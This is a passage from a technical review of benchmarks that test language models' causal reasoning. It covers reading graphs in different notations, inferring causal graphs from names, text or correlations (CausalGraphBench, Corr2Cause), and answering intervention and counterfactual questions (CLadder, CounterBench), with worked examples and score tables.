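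A common way to improve accuracy is to sample several answers and keep the most frequent, but this works less well when a problem has several valid adjustment sets. Correct votes split between the valid sets, while wrong votes may all go to the same mistake, such as adjusting for C alone. Vaidya and colleagues drew eight answers per problem. In 39% of the batches that contained at least one valid answer, an invalid one won the vote outright. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, voting gave 45.8% accuracy, and picking an answer with the checker gave 68.5%. The models' first answers were right only 14% to 47% of the time, but these are small models from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the best current ones.

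### The same graph in different notations

Before a language model can read a graph, someone has to turn it into text, and there are many ways to do that. Here is the five-variable graph as a list of sentences:

```
A causes C. A causes X. B causes C. B causes Y.
C causes X. C causes Y. X causes Y.
```

And here it is as an adjacency matrix, where a 1 means that the variable at the start of the row causes the variable at the top of the column:

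```
    A  B  C  X  Y
A   0  0  1  1  0
B   0  0  1  0  1
C   0  0  0  1  1
X   0  0  0  0  1
Y   0  0  0  0  0
```

A causal graph written as sentences contains the same information as one written as a matrix. *CausalGraph2LLM* (Sheth, Fatemi and Fritz, 2024) tested whether models could use that information equally well in seven notations, including sentences, matrices, plain lists of pairs, and the file formats JSON, GraphML and Graphviz. Its 747,754 queries cover synthetic graphs with 20 or 30 variables and two well-known graphs with real variable names, one about car insurance and one about patient monitoring in intensive care. Graph-level queries ask for every variable of some kind, such as all the confounders of a pair, while node-level queries ask whether one particular variable is of that kind.

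Scores depended heavily on the notation used for the graph. Sheth and colleagues scored graph-level answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missing items and wrongly included ones. GPT-4 averaged 0.81 with GraphML and 0.14 with the adjacency matrix. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score for naming a variable's parents ranged from 0.97 with JSON to 0.07 with the matrix. Sheth and colleagues summarise the deviations for these two models as about 60%.

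The formats themselves explain some of these results. The JSON version lists the parents of each variable, so a model can look up parents directly but has to search every entry to find children, and Gemini scored only 0.56 on children. In a matrix, the 1s in the fourth column mark the parents of X. A model receives the text as one long sequence, so it has to count to the fourth digit of every row to find them. A matrix for 30 variables has 900 digits, nearly all of them zeros.

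The order in which the arrows were listed affected how well GPT-4 found variables that have no effects. It scored 0.89 when the list began with those variables and 0.61 when it began with variables that have no causes.

Node-level questions were easier than graph-level ones. Sheth and colleagues suggest that listing everything requires understanding the whole graph, and that one mistake can lead to others. Some of the difference must also come from yes-or-no answers being easier to guess.

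On the insurance and intensive care graphs, models generally did better with real variable names than with random labels. The arrows were the same in both versions, so a model that relied only on the arrows should have gained nothing from the names. The names also caused errors. With real names, GPT-4 more often listed effects that were not in the insurance graph, apparently because they were plausible. Sheth and colleagues then reversed the arrows while keeping the names, so that the graph contradicted common sense, and most scores fell below those for the original graph with random labels. GPT-3.5's score for parents on the insurance graph fell from 0.39 to 0.10, but GPT-4's score for children rose from 0.88 to 0.96. Reversing a graph also turns every parent into a child, which can change how hard the question is, so isolating the effect of the names would have required testing a reversed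 graph with random labels.

### What has changed since 2024

Both benchmarks are now mostly of historical interest, because their results come from models from 2024 or earlier, and small graphs in a sensible notation no longer cause models much trouble. By October 2026, all twelve agents that Leban and colleagues tested could almost perfectly recover the graph implied by a written story, which is harder than reading one from a list. The twelve included open models with 26 and 35 billion parameters.

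Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) tested reading more directly in *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, a correct graph and a claim to check against it. Some connections in these graphs had no arrowhead because data could not determine their direction, and a claim counted as true only if it held for every permissible way of adding the arrowheads. The model judged 121 of 128 claims correctly from the graph alone.

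Sun and colleagues also checked whether the answers depended on the graph. In 192 cases, they swapped the graph for another valid one that made the opposite answer correct, and the model changed its answer in 173. When they only shuffled the order in which the same graph was written, the model changed 2 answers. This is better evidence that the model reads the graph than any of CLEAR's four criteria, since a model that relied on the wording of the claim would have given the same answer for both graphs. When the model could also see the original description of the data, which contradicted the swapped graph, only 28% of its answers followed the graph. This is not necessarily a failure, since the two sources conflicted, but it suggests that a model that can read a graph in isolation may not rely on it when other information is present.

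Notation still matters, though less for large models. *Lost in Serialization* (Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 49 kinds of task using general, non-causal graphs. The open model gpt-oss-120B scored 88% in three of four text formats and lower in the fourth. Adjacency matrices often still lowered scores. The most fragile models were small ones that other researchers had trained specifically on graph problems. Their accuracy varied about three times as much between formats as gpt-oss-120B's did. In one task, the correct answer in the standard dataset always split the nodes into a low-numbered group and a high-numbered group. The specialised models seem to have learned that pattern, because their scores dropped when Herbst and colleagues renumbered the nodes. Special training can therefore raise a benchmark score without improving the ability to read graphs.

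Later papers still report problems. *GRAIN* (2026) again measured sensitivity to node names and task wording, and used reinforcement learning to reduce it. *Detecting Differences Is Not Understanding Structure* (2026) reports that language models fail to recognize whether two graphs written as text are the same apart from their labels. Its test includes pairs of different graphs whose nodes have matching numbers of connections, so counting connections is not enough to tell them apart.

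Size is the other difficulty. In the GraphWalks benchmark, a model receives a very long list of connections and has to carry out a breadth-first search, starting at one node and working outwards step by step. Finding all the descendants of a variable in a causal graph is the same kind of search. In June 2026, Anthropic reported scores of 79.4% for Claude Mythos 5 and 68.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 on inputs of a million tokens (the short chunks of text that models process). LLM Stats' *Graphwalks BFS >128k*, a leaderboard for inputs of more than 128,000 tokens, lists GPT-5.5 at 45.4%. Some graphs are too large to fit into a prompt. *Evaluating LLMs on Large-Scale Graph Property Estimation* (Maurya and Liu, 2026) uses graphs with up to millions of nodes and gives the model only samples from random walks through them, so the model has to estimate each graph's properties from those samples.

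These failures matter less for an agent that can run code. A few lines of Python can search a graph of any realistic size without mistakes, and Vaidya and colleagues' checker takes at most eight milliseconds per answer. For such an agent, knowing which question the program should answer matters more than being able to search the graph unaided.

### Why the other abilities need more than reading

A high score on these tests shows that a model can apply the definitions to a graph it is given. Other causal tasks, such as estimating a treatment's effect, depend on this ability. In the example, a model that adjusts for C alone will get a biased estimate even if its arithmetic is correct.

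But the arrows may be wrong. Suppose the doctors did know about the kidney condition and took it into account when choosing whom to treat. The true graph then has an eighth arrow, from B to X, which creates the backdoor path X ← B → Y. Adjusting for A and C leaves that path open. A model given the seven-arrow graph would still recommend adjusting for A and C, and an evaluator would mark the answer correct. *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025) warns that standard procedures applied to an inferred graph can return invalid sets without the user realising it. It also notes that algorithms can already list every valid adjustment set once the graph is known, so for many practical purposes getting the graph right is the harder part.

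The test questions also specify which concept to use. A question such as "Is {A, C} a valid backdoor adjustment set for X and Y?" names the method, the treatment and the outcome. A hospital manager who asks whether a treatment works will not mention adjustment sets, so the model has to work out that it needs one. In Leban and colleagues' tests, even the agents that recovered the graphs almost perfectly varied widely in how well they judged whether the effect could be computed from the graph.

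## Inferring a causal graph from knowledge, text or correlations

Someone who wants to know whether a treatment works rarely has a finished causal graph. They may have a list of variables, a written description or some statistics, and a model that helps them has to infer the graph's arrows from that. Researchers call all of these tasks causal discovery, but the tests measure different things depending on which input the model is given.

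| The model receives | It returns | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Names of variables | Arrows between them | It knows what causes what |
| A text about some events or a system | The graph that the text describes | It understood the text, or already knew the subject |
| A list of correlations and independences | Which causal claims must be true | It can derive structure from statistics |

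### Scoring a proposed graph

*CausalGraphBench* (Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín, 2025) is a benchmark of published graphs. One graph, about lung cancer, has four arrows: pollution and smoking each affect cancer, and cancer affects both the X-ray result and breathlessness. A model might get three of these arrows right, but reverse the one between cancer and breathlessness and add an arrow from smoking to breathlessness.

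Precision is the share of proposed arrows that are in the reference graph, here 3 of 5, or 0.6. Recall is the share of reference arrows that the model found, here 3 of 4, or 0.75. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.67.

Structural Hamming distance counts the corrections needed to turn the proposed graph into the reference graph. Babakov and colleagues count a reversed arrow as two errors, so the distance is 3. They divide it by the number of arrows in the reference graph to get 0.75. Other researchers divide by the number of ordered pairs of variables, which is 20 for five variables, and would report the same distance as 0.15.

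A model that proposes no arrows has an F1 of zero, but its distance per reference arrow is always 1. Adding an arrow lowers the expected distance only if the arrow is more likely to be right than wrong, so the distance favours cautious models.

Calibration concerns confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

### From variable names

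In 2023, Kıcıman, Ness, Sharma and Tan tested GPT models on the Tübingen pairs, a collection of 108 pairs of real variables. Its makers intended it for statistical algorithms that use measurements of two variables to infer which affects the other. The language models received only the variables' names and descriptions. *Evaluating Interventional Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Kasetty, Mahajan and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced the finding, reports that the models were right up to 96% of the time.

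Anyone who knows that mountains are cold can say that altitude affects temperature without seeing any measurements. Kasetty and colleagues therefore treat the result as retrieval of known facts. *Causal Parrots* (2023) argues that language models recite causal facts from their training text, and adds that the collection's answers are not all guaranteed to be correct. The test is also easier than drawing a graph, because every pair has an arrow and the model only has to choose its direction.

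CausalGraphBench tests whether a model can construct a whole causal graph from the graph's subject, its purpose and a description of each variable, without any data. Fourteen of the benchmark's 35 graphs come from public repositories and have a median of 42 variables. Babakov and colleagues took the other 21 from academic papers, mostly by copying diagrams by hand, and these have a median of 14 variables.

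GPT-4o did much better when it listed all the arrows in one answer than when it judged each pair of variables separately. On graphs of up to ten variables, its distance from the reference graph, per reference arrow, was 0.65 with the single answer and 1.67 with separate questions. With separate questions, it missed fewer arrows (18% compared with 39%) but produced 1.49 false arrows for every true one, compared with 0.26. Babakov and colleagues suggest that asking about a few variables at a time leads a model to overrate the links between them and neglect the rest of the graph.

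Larger graphs were harder. Across all 35 graphs, GPT-4o's single answer had an average distance of 1.0, the same as an empty graph. GPT-4o still found about a third of the arrows, and about half of the arrows it proposed were right. More elaborate methods, such as having several simulated experts vote on each arrow, gave no significant improvement.

Some of these graphs have been online for decades, so they may be in models' training data. Babakov and colleagues tested for this by giving a model only the graph's source and asking it to name the variables. If it named nearly all of them, they asked for the arrows too. GPT-4o reproduced the lung cancer graph exactly. It named 95% of the variables in Alarm, a 37-variable graph about patient monitoring, but got many of the arrows wrong.

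GPT-4o's distance was 0.06 on the small graphs it had apparently seen and 0.80 on other small graphs. This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of contamination, because only two small graphs showed signs of it. Both were about lung disease, and a model could guess much of either from general knowledge. GPT-4o did worse on Alarm than on unseen graphs of similar size.

*Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) compares a language model with the PC algorithm, a statistical method. The model's F1 was far higher on Asia, the older of the two lung disease graphs. Its lead was much smaller on a graph about Alzheimer's disease that experts completed after the model's training data ended. *Schema-Guided LLM Verification and Conflict Resolution between LLM-Based and Data-Driven Causal Discovery* (2026) repeated the name test on six graphs and found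 high recall only for the Sachs graph, but notes that the test cannot rule out earlier exposure to the others.

Even when the graph is new, a test of this kind mostly measures causal knowledge, because the model has no evidence to reason from. A model that does not know how a coal gasifier fails cannot work it out from the names of the parts. A model can only reason about which of the causes it knows are direct.

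### Direct and indirect causes

Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, took every ordered pair of variables (A, B) in six of the CausalGraphBench graphs and asked 12 open models whether A directly causes B and how confident they were, from 0 to 100. With five styles of prompt, this came to about 2.5 million questions. The models had 4 to 72 billion parameters, so they are well below the current frontier.

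The models accepted far too many arrows. The larger models' average F1 was 0.68 on Asia, where five of the 12 models showed signs of having seen the graph, but 0.30 on a graph about river ecology and 0.03 on Munin1, a medical graph with 186 variables. Much of this decline occurs because true arrows are rarer in large graphs. If 1% of ordered pairs have an arrow, a model that finds half of them and wrongly accepts 28% of the other pairs has a precision of less than 2%, which is about what the models achieved on Munin1.

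Kumar and colleagues sorted the pairs without an arrow from A to B by how the reference graph connects them:

| Relation in the reference graph | Models wrongly said that A directly causes B | Share of these errors with confidence of 80 or more |
|---|---|---|
| B directly causes A | 36.0% | 84.6% |
| A causes B only through other variables | 40.0% | 80.8% |
| Anything else | 28.2% | 78.4% |

The confusion between direct and indirect causes is understandable. In one of the paper's examples, exposure to a virus causes infection, and infection causes a positive test. Most people would agree that exposure causes positive tests. The graph has no arrow from exposure to the test only because it includes infection as a variable, and without that variable the arrow would be correct. Whether a cause is direct therefore depends on which variables are in the graph, and people writing about viruses ordinarily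 have no reason to specify this. Asking about one pair of variables also makes it easy to overlook a variable between them.

This explains only a small part of the overcounting. About 89% of the false arrows joined pairs in the last row, because such pairs are common, although some of those pairs will share a common cause. Kumar and colleagues also tried a single question with three options (A causes B, B causes A, or neither directly causes the other), but it did not reliably help. For Llama-3.3-70B, average recall over four graphs rose from 0.08 to 0.80, but the model added so many false arrows that the structural distance quadrupled.

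The models' stated confidence did not help identify their errors. Given a correct and an incorrect answer picked at random, the larger models were more confident in the correct one only 45% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Scoring each answer by how many of the five prompts produced it raised this figure to 77%, but with only six graphs the improvement was not statistically significant. Keeping only arrows with at least 80% agreement removed 45% of the proposed arrows and raised precision from 0.25 to 0.33, but F1 barely changed because some true arrows were removed too. Kumar and colleagues recommend treating a model's arrows as suggestions to check against other evidence.

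### From text

A document can supply facts that a model doesn't already know. For *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?*, Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) collected 292 academic papers, each centred on one causal diagram. They removed the diagram and explicit references to it, then asked models to reconstruct it from the remaining text, which averaged about 40,000 characters. The diagrams averaged 25 variables and 37 arrows. About 90% contain feedback loops, so those are not causal graphs in Pearl's sense, but models did about equally well on diagrams with and without loops.

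The prompt gave the number of variables, but models had to choose the variables and the arrows between them. Another language model graded the results because a model might name the same variable differently, writing "rainfall" where the paper's diagram has "annual precipitation".

Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average F1, 0.535, followed by GPT-5.2 with 0.510. Supplying the correct variable names raised Claude's score only to 0.551. The models almost never reversed an otherwise correct arrow. They also rarely invented relations. The text gave some support for 85% to 90% of the arrows they proposed, but only 17% to 33% matched an arrow in the diagram.

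Saklad and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is causal reasoning. Their results also fit a less worrying explanation, that a long paper supports many more arrows than its authors drew and a model cannot infer which ones they chose. This would explain why the agents that Leban and colleagues tested could recover graphs almost perfectly from stories that were each written to match one particular graph. However, some of the errors are real failures. For example, one paper names sunshine, precipitation and arable land as the natural basis of farming, and its diagram has arrows from all three to grain output. DeepSeek R1's reasoning included precipitation, but its graph left out both precipitation and sunshine.

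Scores depended heavily on explicitness, which Saklad and colleagues define as the share of the diagram's variables that the text mentions or implies. F1 was about half as high for the least explicit texts as for the most explicit. Some drop is unavoidable, because no reader can find a variable that the text never mentions. Text length made little difference. The models' average scores changed by −0.03 to +0.08 from the shortest quarter of the texts to the longest.

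Structural distance can be misleading. In the same results, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest F1 of the ten models (0.295) but the best structural distance relative to the number of possible arrows.

In *LLMs Struggle to Balance Reasoning and World Knowledge in Causal Narrative Understanding*, Yamin, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used short stories whose causal chains are mostly explicit. In one story, a stressful job makes a woman lose sleep, which makes her unusually cheerful, which improves her thinking. They asked models, mainly GPT-4o, whether one event in a story causes another. They also asked for the story's whole causal graph and had a program read the answer from it.

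The table gives GPT-4o's accuracy on stories built from a large database of causal claims. A language model wrote some of the stories, and the others use sentences from the web and Wikipedia. A conflict means the story contradicts what is typical according to the model.

| Stories | Direct question | Step-by-step reasoning | Answer read from the extracted graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-written, no conflict | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
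| Model-written, conflict | 67.2% | 73.1% | 98.7% |
| Collected sentences, no conflict | 90.9% | 89.2% | 97.9% |
| Collected sentences, conflict | 52.1% | 57.6% | 93.2% |

GPT-4o could therefore extract the right arrows from a surprising story but often failed to use them when answering questions about it. Similarly, when a story mentioned effects before their causes, accuracy on direct questions fell but the extracted graphs were just as good. When GPT-4o received its own graph together with the story, the benefit of the graph disappeared and the model made the same mistakes again.

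The figures for collected sentences probably overstate the problem. In one story, fatigue causes accidents in mines and factories, and "these accidents" are the country's leading cause of injury for people aged 1 to 34. A careful reader might well doubt that the two sentences are about the same accidents, and so not link fatigue to the injuries. The model-written stories are more coherent, but the gap there is still more than thirty points. GPT-4o is an old model, so the size of the gap may not apply to current models.

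### When the reference graph is itself a choice

In most of these tests, an arrow counts as false if the people who drew the graph did not include it. They may have left it out because the effect was weak, they did not know about it, or they described the system at a different level of detail.

The original Asia graph, for example, includes a variable for whether a patient has either tuberculosis or lung cancer, and both diseases affect the X-ray result only through that variable. CausalGraphBench uses a version without it, in which both diseases affect the X-ray result directly. An arrow from lung cancer to the X-ray result is therefore correct under the benchmark, although it would be an error under the original graph.

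Kumar and colleagues accept that some of the arrows they counted as false may be causally valid. This is less likely for reversed arrows, because an acyclic graph cannot contain both directions and experts are less likely to disagree about which way an effect runs. Experts may also have missed some arrows in Munin1, but surely not the thousands needed to explain the results. Even the larger models disagreed with the reference graph on about 27% of its 34,410 ordered pairs, which is more than 9,000 errors.

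The objection is stronger for the diagrams from academic papers, since the text supports most of the arrows that models proposed. Saklad and colleagues had a second person transcribe a sample of the diagrams, and the two versions agreed almost perfectly. This shows that the copying was accurate, but not that another expert would have drawn the same diagram. Measuring that would require several experts to draw graphs independently from the same material. A model that disagreed with each expert no more than the experts disagreed with one another would be doing as well as the test could measure.

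### What correlations can reveal

Questions about correlations avoid this problem, because the correct answer follows from stated premises. Suppose A and C are correlated, but become independent among cases with the same value of B. Three graphs fit:

- the chain A → B → C
- the reverse chain A ← B ← C
- the fork A ← B → C

As with the two graphs of the clinic, the corresponding ways of writing the joint distribution are equal:

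P(a) P(b | a) P(c | b) = P(c) P(b | c) P(a | b) = P(b) P(a | b) P(c | b)

Graphs like these, which imply the same independences, are Markov equivalent, and observational data cannot distinguish them without further assumptions. The collider A → B ← C is not equivalent to the other three, because A and C are independent in it unless we condition on B. Data can therefore reveal some colliders, and these often determine the direction of other arrows.

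Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they join the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders whose causes are not joined by an arrow. The clinic's two graphs are equivalent because both join all three pairs, so neither can have such a collider. Choosing between equivalent graphs requires other evidence, such as the interventions that *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (2026) adds as a second stage.

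### Corr2Cause

In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) turned this theory into a benchmark called Corr2Cause. They generated all 6,325 distinct causal graphs with two to six variables, used d-separation to work out which independences each implies, and grouped the graphs into 2,376 Markov equivalence classes.

Each item gives the correlations and independences for one class of graphs and a claim about two variables, such as that one directly causes the other or that they have a common cause. The label is "yes" only if the claim holds in every graph in the class. Each item states that there are no hidden variables. The labels also rely on faithfulness, the assumption that variables are never independent merely because two effects cancel out.

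For example, suppose A and C are independent, and both are correlated with B. The only graph that fits is the collider, so "A directly causes B" gets a "yes". If A and C are instead correlated but independent given B, the same claim gets a "no", because it holds in the chain from A to C but not in the reverse chain or the fork. A "no" can therefore mean either that a claim is false or that the evidence does not settle it, and Corr2Cause does not test whether a model can distinguish the two cases.

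Only 180 of the 1,162 test items have the answer "yes", so a model that always answers "no" is right 85% of the time. Researchers therefore report F1 for the "yes" answers, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Jin and colleagues tested 17 models in 2023 and found that they performed close to random guessing. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar, 2025) lists GPT-4's F1 as 29.1, compared with 20.4 for guessing.

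Models fine-tuned on more than 200,000 similar items scored well on the task, but their scores fell when Jin and colleagues changed the wording of the items without changing the logic. A fine-tuned RoBERTa model, much smaller than GPT-4, scored 94.7 on the original items and 55.5 on paraphrased claims. Renaming the variables reduced a fine-tuned GPT-3's score from 85.5 to 47.0. The models had therefore learned something about the wording as well as, or instead of, the reasoning.

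Later models did far better without such training. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar gave them the steps of the PC algorithm, which solves these items exactly. The algorithm links every pair of variables, then removes the link between any two that are independent, either on their own or given some other variables. Next it identifies colliders, and then it directs any remaining link for which the opposite direction would create a cycle or a new collider. Sun and colleagues also put these steps in the prompt, and in one condition had the model write the resulting graph in a fixed format before judging the claim.

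| Model | Method | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (2025) | All steps in one prompt | 66.3 |
| o3-mini (2025) | A separate prompt for each stage | 83.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | All steps in one prompt | 77.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (2026) | Writes down the graph first | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | All steps in one prompt | 85.4 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | Writes down the graph first | 88.6 |

These models are small or medium-sized, so the best current ones may well score higher. Rewording also matters much less than it did. In single runs, Qwen3.5-27B scored 86.4 on the standard items when it wrote down the graph, 82.8 with renamed variables and 84.2 with paraphrased claims. The benchmark has been public since 2023, so contamination could explain some of the improvement. However, Sun and colleagues also tested new items with seven variables, more than any in Corr2Cause. On one set built from random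 graphs, Qwen3.5-27B scored 91.9 when it wrote down the graph and 28.4 when it did not.

When Sun and colleagues replaced instructions giving the steps of the PC algorithm with a general request for a causal analysis, Qwen3.5-27B's score on the standard items fell from 86.4 to 36.2. The high scores therefore show that the model can carry out a causal discovery method it is given, but not that it can choose the right method for a problem. Most of the errors it still made with the PC instructions came from building the graph. On a sample of 128 items, it produced no usable graph for six, and supplying the correct graph fixed most of those. Where it had produced a usable graph, replacing it with the correct one changed none of its answers.

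## Answering questions about interventions and counterfactuals

With a causal graph and some probabilities, a model can calculate what an action would do, or what would have happened if something had been different. To test this, researchers usually write a program that generates a small causal system, computes the answer to a question about it, and turns the question into a story.

### How CLadder generates a question

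The best-known program of this kind is CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, describe how it works and count more than 20 later evaluations that used its questions. Each question describes a graph and usually gives some probabilities, and the answer is always yes or no. There are ten types of query, illustrated here with questions about the clinic:

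| Rung | Query type | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Marginal probability | Is a patient more likely than not to recover? |
| Association | Correlation | Is recovery more common among treated patients? |
| Association | Explaining away | Among patients with high blood pressure, does having one cause of it make another cause less likely? |
| Intervention | Average treatment effect | Would treating everyone raise the recovery rate? |
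| Intervention | Backdoor adjustment | To find the effect, is it better to compare patients at each blood pressure than all together? |
| Intervention | Collider bias | Two traits are correlated among hospital patients. Does one affect the other? |
| Counterfactual | Deterministic counterfactual | Under fixed rules, would this patient have recovered without treatment? |
| Counterfactual | Effect of treatment on the treated | Would the treated patients have recovered less often without treatment? |
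| Counterfactual | Natural direct effect | Would treatment help if blood pressure stayed as it would be without treatment? |
| Counterfactual | Natural indirect effect | Would the change in blood pressure that treatment causes help by itself? |

This grouping follows Pearl's definitions. In their own table, Clarke and colleagues list explaining away and the effect of treatment on the treated under intervention, and collider bias under association.

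Some counterfactual questions can be answered from ordinary records. In the version of the clinic where blood pressure is a confounder, 80% of the treated patients have high pressure. Without treatment, these patients would have recovered at a rate of 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.48, compared with their actual rate of 0.58. The clinic can therefore conclude that treatment led to a net ten more recoveries per hundred treated patients, although it can't tell which patients benefited.

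To generate a question, CLadder samples a graph, a query type and a set of probabilities, computes the answer and fills in a text template. Suppose it picks a graph with arrows from X to M, from X to Y and from M to Y, and the natural indirect effect as the query. With invented names and numbers, the result might read:

> In this world, evening coffee directly affects sleep and alertness, and sleep directly affects alertness. Without coffee, 80% of people sleep well. With coffee, 50% do. Of the people who drink no coffee, 70% are alert after sleeping well and 30% after sleeping badly. For coffee drinkers, these figures are 90% and 60%. Does coffee increase alertness through its effect on sleep?

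The natural indirect effect leaves coffee itself out and changes only how well people sleep:

NIE = Σ P(Y | X = 0, m) [P(m | X = 1) − P(m | X = 0)]

Among people who drink no coffee, the share who are alert is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62. If they slept as coffee drinkers do, the share would be 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.50. The effect through sleep is −0.12, so the answer is no. But coffee drinkers are more alert overall (0.75 compared with 0.62), because the direct effect of coffee outweighs the effect of lost sleep. A model that only compared the two groups would answer yes.

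The number does not affect the score, so a model that wrongly computed −0.02 would still get full marks for this question. A model that guessed would be right half the time.

Jin and colleagues also designed a prompt for such questions, called CausalCoT. It asks the model to extract the graph, identify the type of query, write the query as a formula, collect the relevant numbers and calculate the answer. Identifying the query is the crucial step in the coffee example, because the same text could precede a question about the total effect, and comparing the two groups would then be correct.

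In 2023, OpenAI's text-davinci models did only slightly better than guessing, and Jin and colleagues concluded that language models "may still be far from reasoning reliably about causality". Replacing the nouns in the questions with nonsense words barely changed the scores, which suggests that the models relied little on remembered facts. Clarke and colleagues later gave older models 9,866 newly generated questions without special prompting. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 55.5% and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 71.0%. The best recent models score above 90%, though Clarke and colleagues attribute this mainly to surface patterns in the questions.

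### The three steps of a counterfactual

Pearl calls the steps of a counterfactual calculation abduction, action and prediction. They are easiest to follow in a system whose rules involve no chance. Suppose an office has a boiler and a spare heater:

- The heater runs if the boiler has failed and someone has plugged the heater in.
- The office is warm if the boiler works or the heater runs.

One morning the heater is running and the office is warm. Would the office have been warm if someone had taken the heater away?

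1. Infer the background state. The heater runs only if the boiler has failed and someone has plugged the heater in, so both must be true this morning.
2. Change the antecedent, which is the "if" part of the question. Set the heater to off, which cuts the arrows into it, and keep everything inferred in the first step.
3. Recompute. The boiler has failed and the heater is off, so the office would have been cold.

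Without the first step, this becomes a question about an intervention, which can have a very different answer. Suppose the boiler works on 99% of days and the heater is independently plugged in on 90% of days.

| Question | Chance that the office is warm |
|---|---|
| Association: the heater is off today. Is the office warm? | 99.9% |
| Intervention: someone takes the heater away. Will the office be warm on a typical day? | 99% |
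| Counterfactual: the heater is running today. Would the office have been warm without it? | 0% |

The evidence may leave the background state uncertain. If we know only that the office is warm, there is a 99.1% chance that the boiler is working (0.99 / 0.999) and a 0.9% chance that it has failed and the heater is running. We then carry out the other two steps for both possibilities and weight the results by these probabilities, which gives a 99.1% chance that the office would have been warm without the heater.

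The earlier calculation for the woman who recovered after treatment followed the same steps, starting from what her recovery implied about her noise value.

### CounterBench

*CounterBench* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,200 counterfactual questions with deterministic rules. Each question involves five to nine events with nonsense names such as "Ziklo", so that remembered facts can't help. Half of the answers are yes. A short example in the same style is "A causes B. B and C together cause D. D causes Y. Would Y occur if not A instead of A?" The answer is no, because without A there is no B, without B no D, and without D no Y.

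The benchmark has five types of question:

- Basic questions change one event.
- Joint questions change several events at once.
- Nested questions change one event and then, within that imagined situation, another.
- Conditional questions add an observation, such as that C occurred.
- Backdoor questions include a common cause of the changed event and a later one.

Chen, Singh and colleagues compared plain prompting with CausalCoT and with their own method, CoIn. CoIn has the model extract the rules and facts, go through the three steps above, and check every predicted value against its rule. If a value does not fit, the model goes back to look for the mistake.

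| Model | Plain prompt | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 75.8% | 89.4% |
| Gemini-1.5-flash | 68.0% | 71.0% | 89.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9% | 74.2% | 91.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4% | 59.8% | 79.9% |
| GPT-3.5 turbo | 50.6% | 49.1% | 58.9% |

A model can score near 50% on this test without guessing. With the plain prompt, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer to every question in four of the five types. This may be because the wording relies on a convention. The expected answer to the example above assumes that B can't happen without A, but "A causes B" does not strictly mean that.

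Two doctoral students with expertise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on 200 of the questions, so people can apply the convention consistently. But the students had first worked through guidelines and practice examples and discussed them together. The CoIn prompt also includes several worked examples, while the plain prompt has none. Part of CoIn's advantage may come from showing models how to read the questions, and the low plain-prompt scores may understate the models' ability. This might also help explain why much newer GPT models still scored near 50% when Clarke and colleagues tested them in 2026.

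CoIn also did better on CLadder's counterfactual questions. When Chen, Singh and colleagues tested Gemini 1.5 models on these, they scored 79.0% with CoIn, compared with 64.8% with CausalCoT and 64.2% with the plain prompt.

CounterBench also sorts the errors that models made with CausalCoT. In 86% of them, the model had the right causal relations but inferred the wrong outcome. Others came from extracting the wrong graph or facts, or from stating a final answer that contradicted the model's own calculation. On Corr2Cause, by contrast, most of Qwen3.5-27B's remaining errors came from building the graph. The difference makes sense, because CounterBench gives the model the causal relations, and the difficulty lies in the long chain of inference that follows.

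### Counterfactuals about coloured grids

Yes-or-no questions are easy to guess, and questions with nonsense names still use familiar wording. CausalARC avoids both problems by using puzzles in which a hidden rule turns one grid of coloured cells into another. *Stress-Testing Reasoning with Causal World Models*, a short paper by Maasch, Kalantari and Khezeli from January 2026, describes tests in which models saw a few pairs of grids and had to predict how an output grid would have looked if someone had altered the input. An answer counted only if every cell was correct. In other tasks, models had to write a program for the rule or identify the logical functions behind it.

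No model was best at everything. Grok 4 was better at predicting grids than at writing programs that produced them, while o4-mini was better at writing the programs. Some prompts included example counterfactual pairs, made by changing the input while keeping the background state fixed. On the counterfactual tasks, 11 of 17 models did at least as well with these examples as without them. This is weak evidence that the examples help, because ties count in their favour and there were only six tasks. For logic and programming, the examples rarely improved accuracy.

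Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) vary the task in another way in *CausalityCheck*, using a tool that turns one causal reasoning dataset into several tasks. They tested 18 models and found two recurring faults: misidentifying causal chains, and relying on experience of what usually happens instead of working out the answer.

### Whether a model's answers agree with each other

A single correct answer gives little evidence of how a model reached it. Another way to test the reasoning is to ask the model to work out the same quantity by different methods and compare the answers.

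*Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models* (Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues, 2025) does this with the probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS), the probability that an outcome would happen with a cause and would not happen without it. In the clinic, it is the share of patients the treatment saves. For patients with high blood pressure, it was 10% in the first noise model and 50% in the second. If a cause never prevents the outcome, as in the first model, the PNS equals the average treatment effect.

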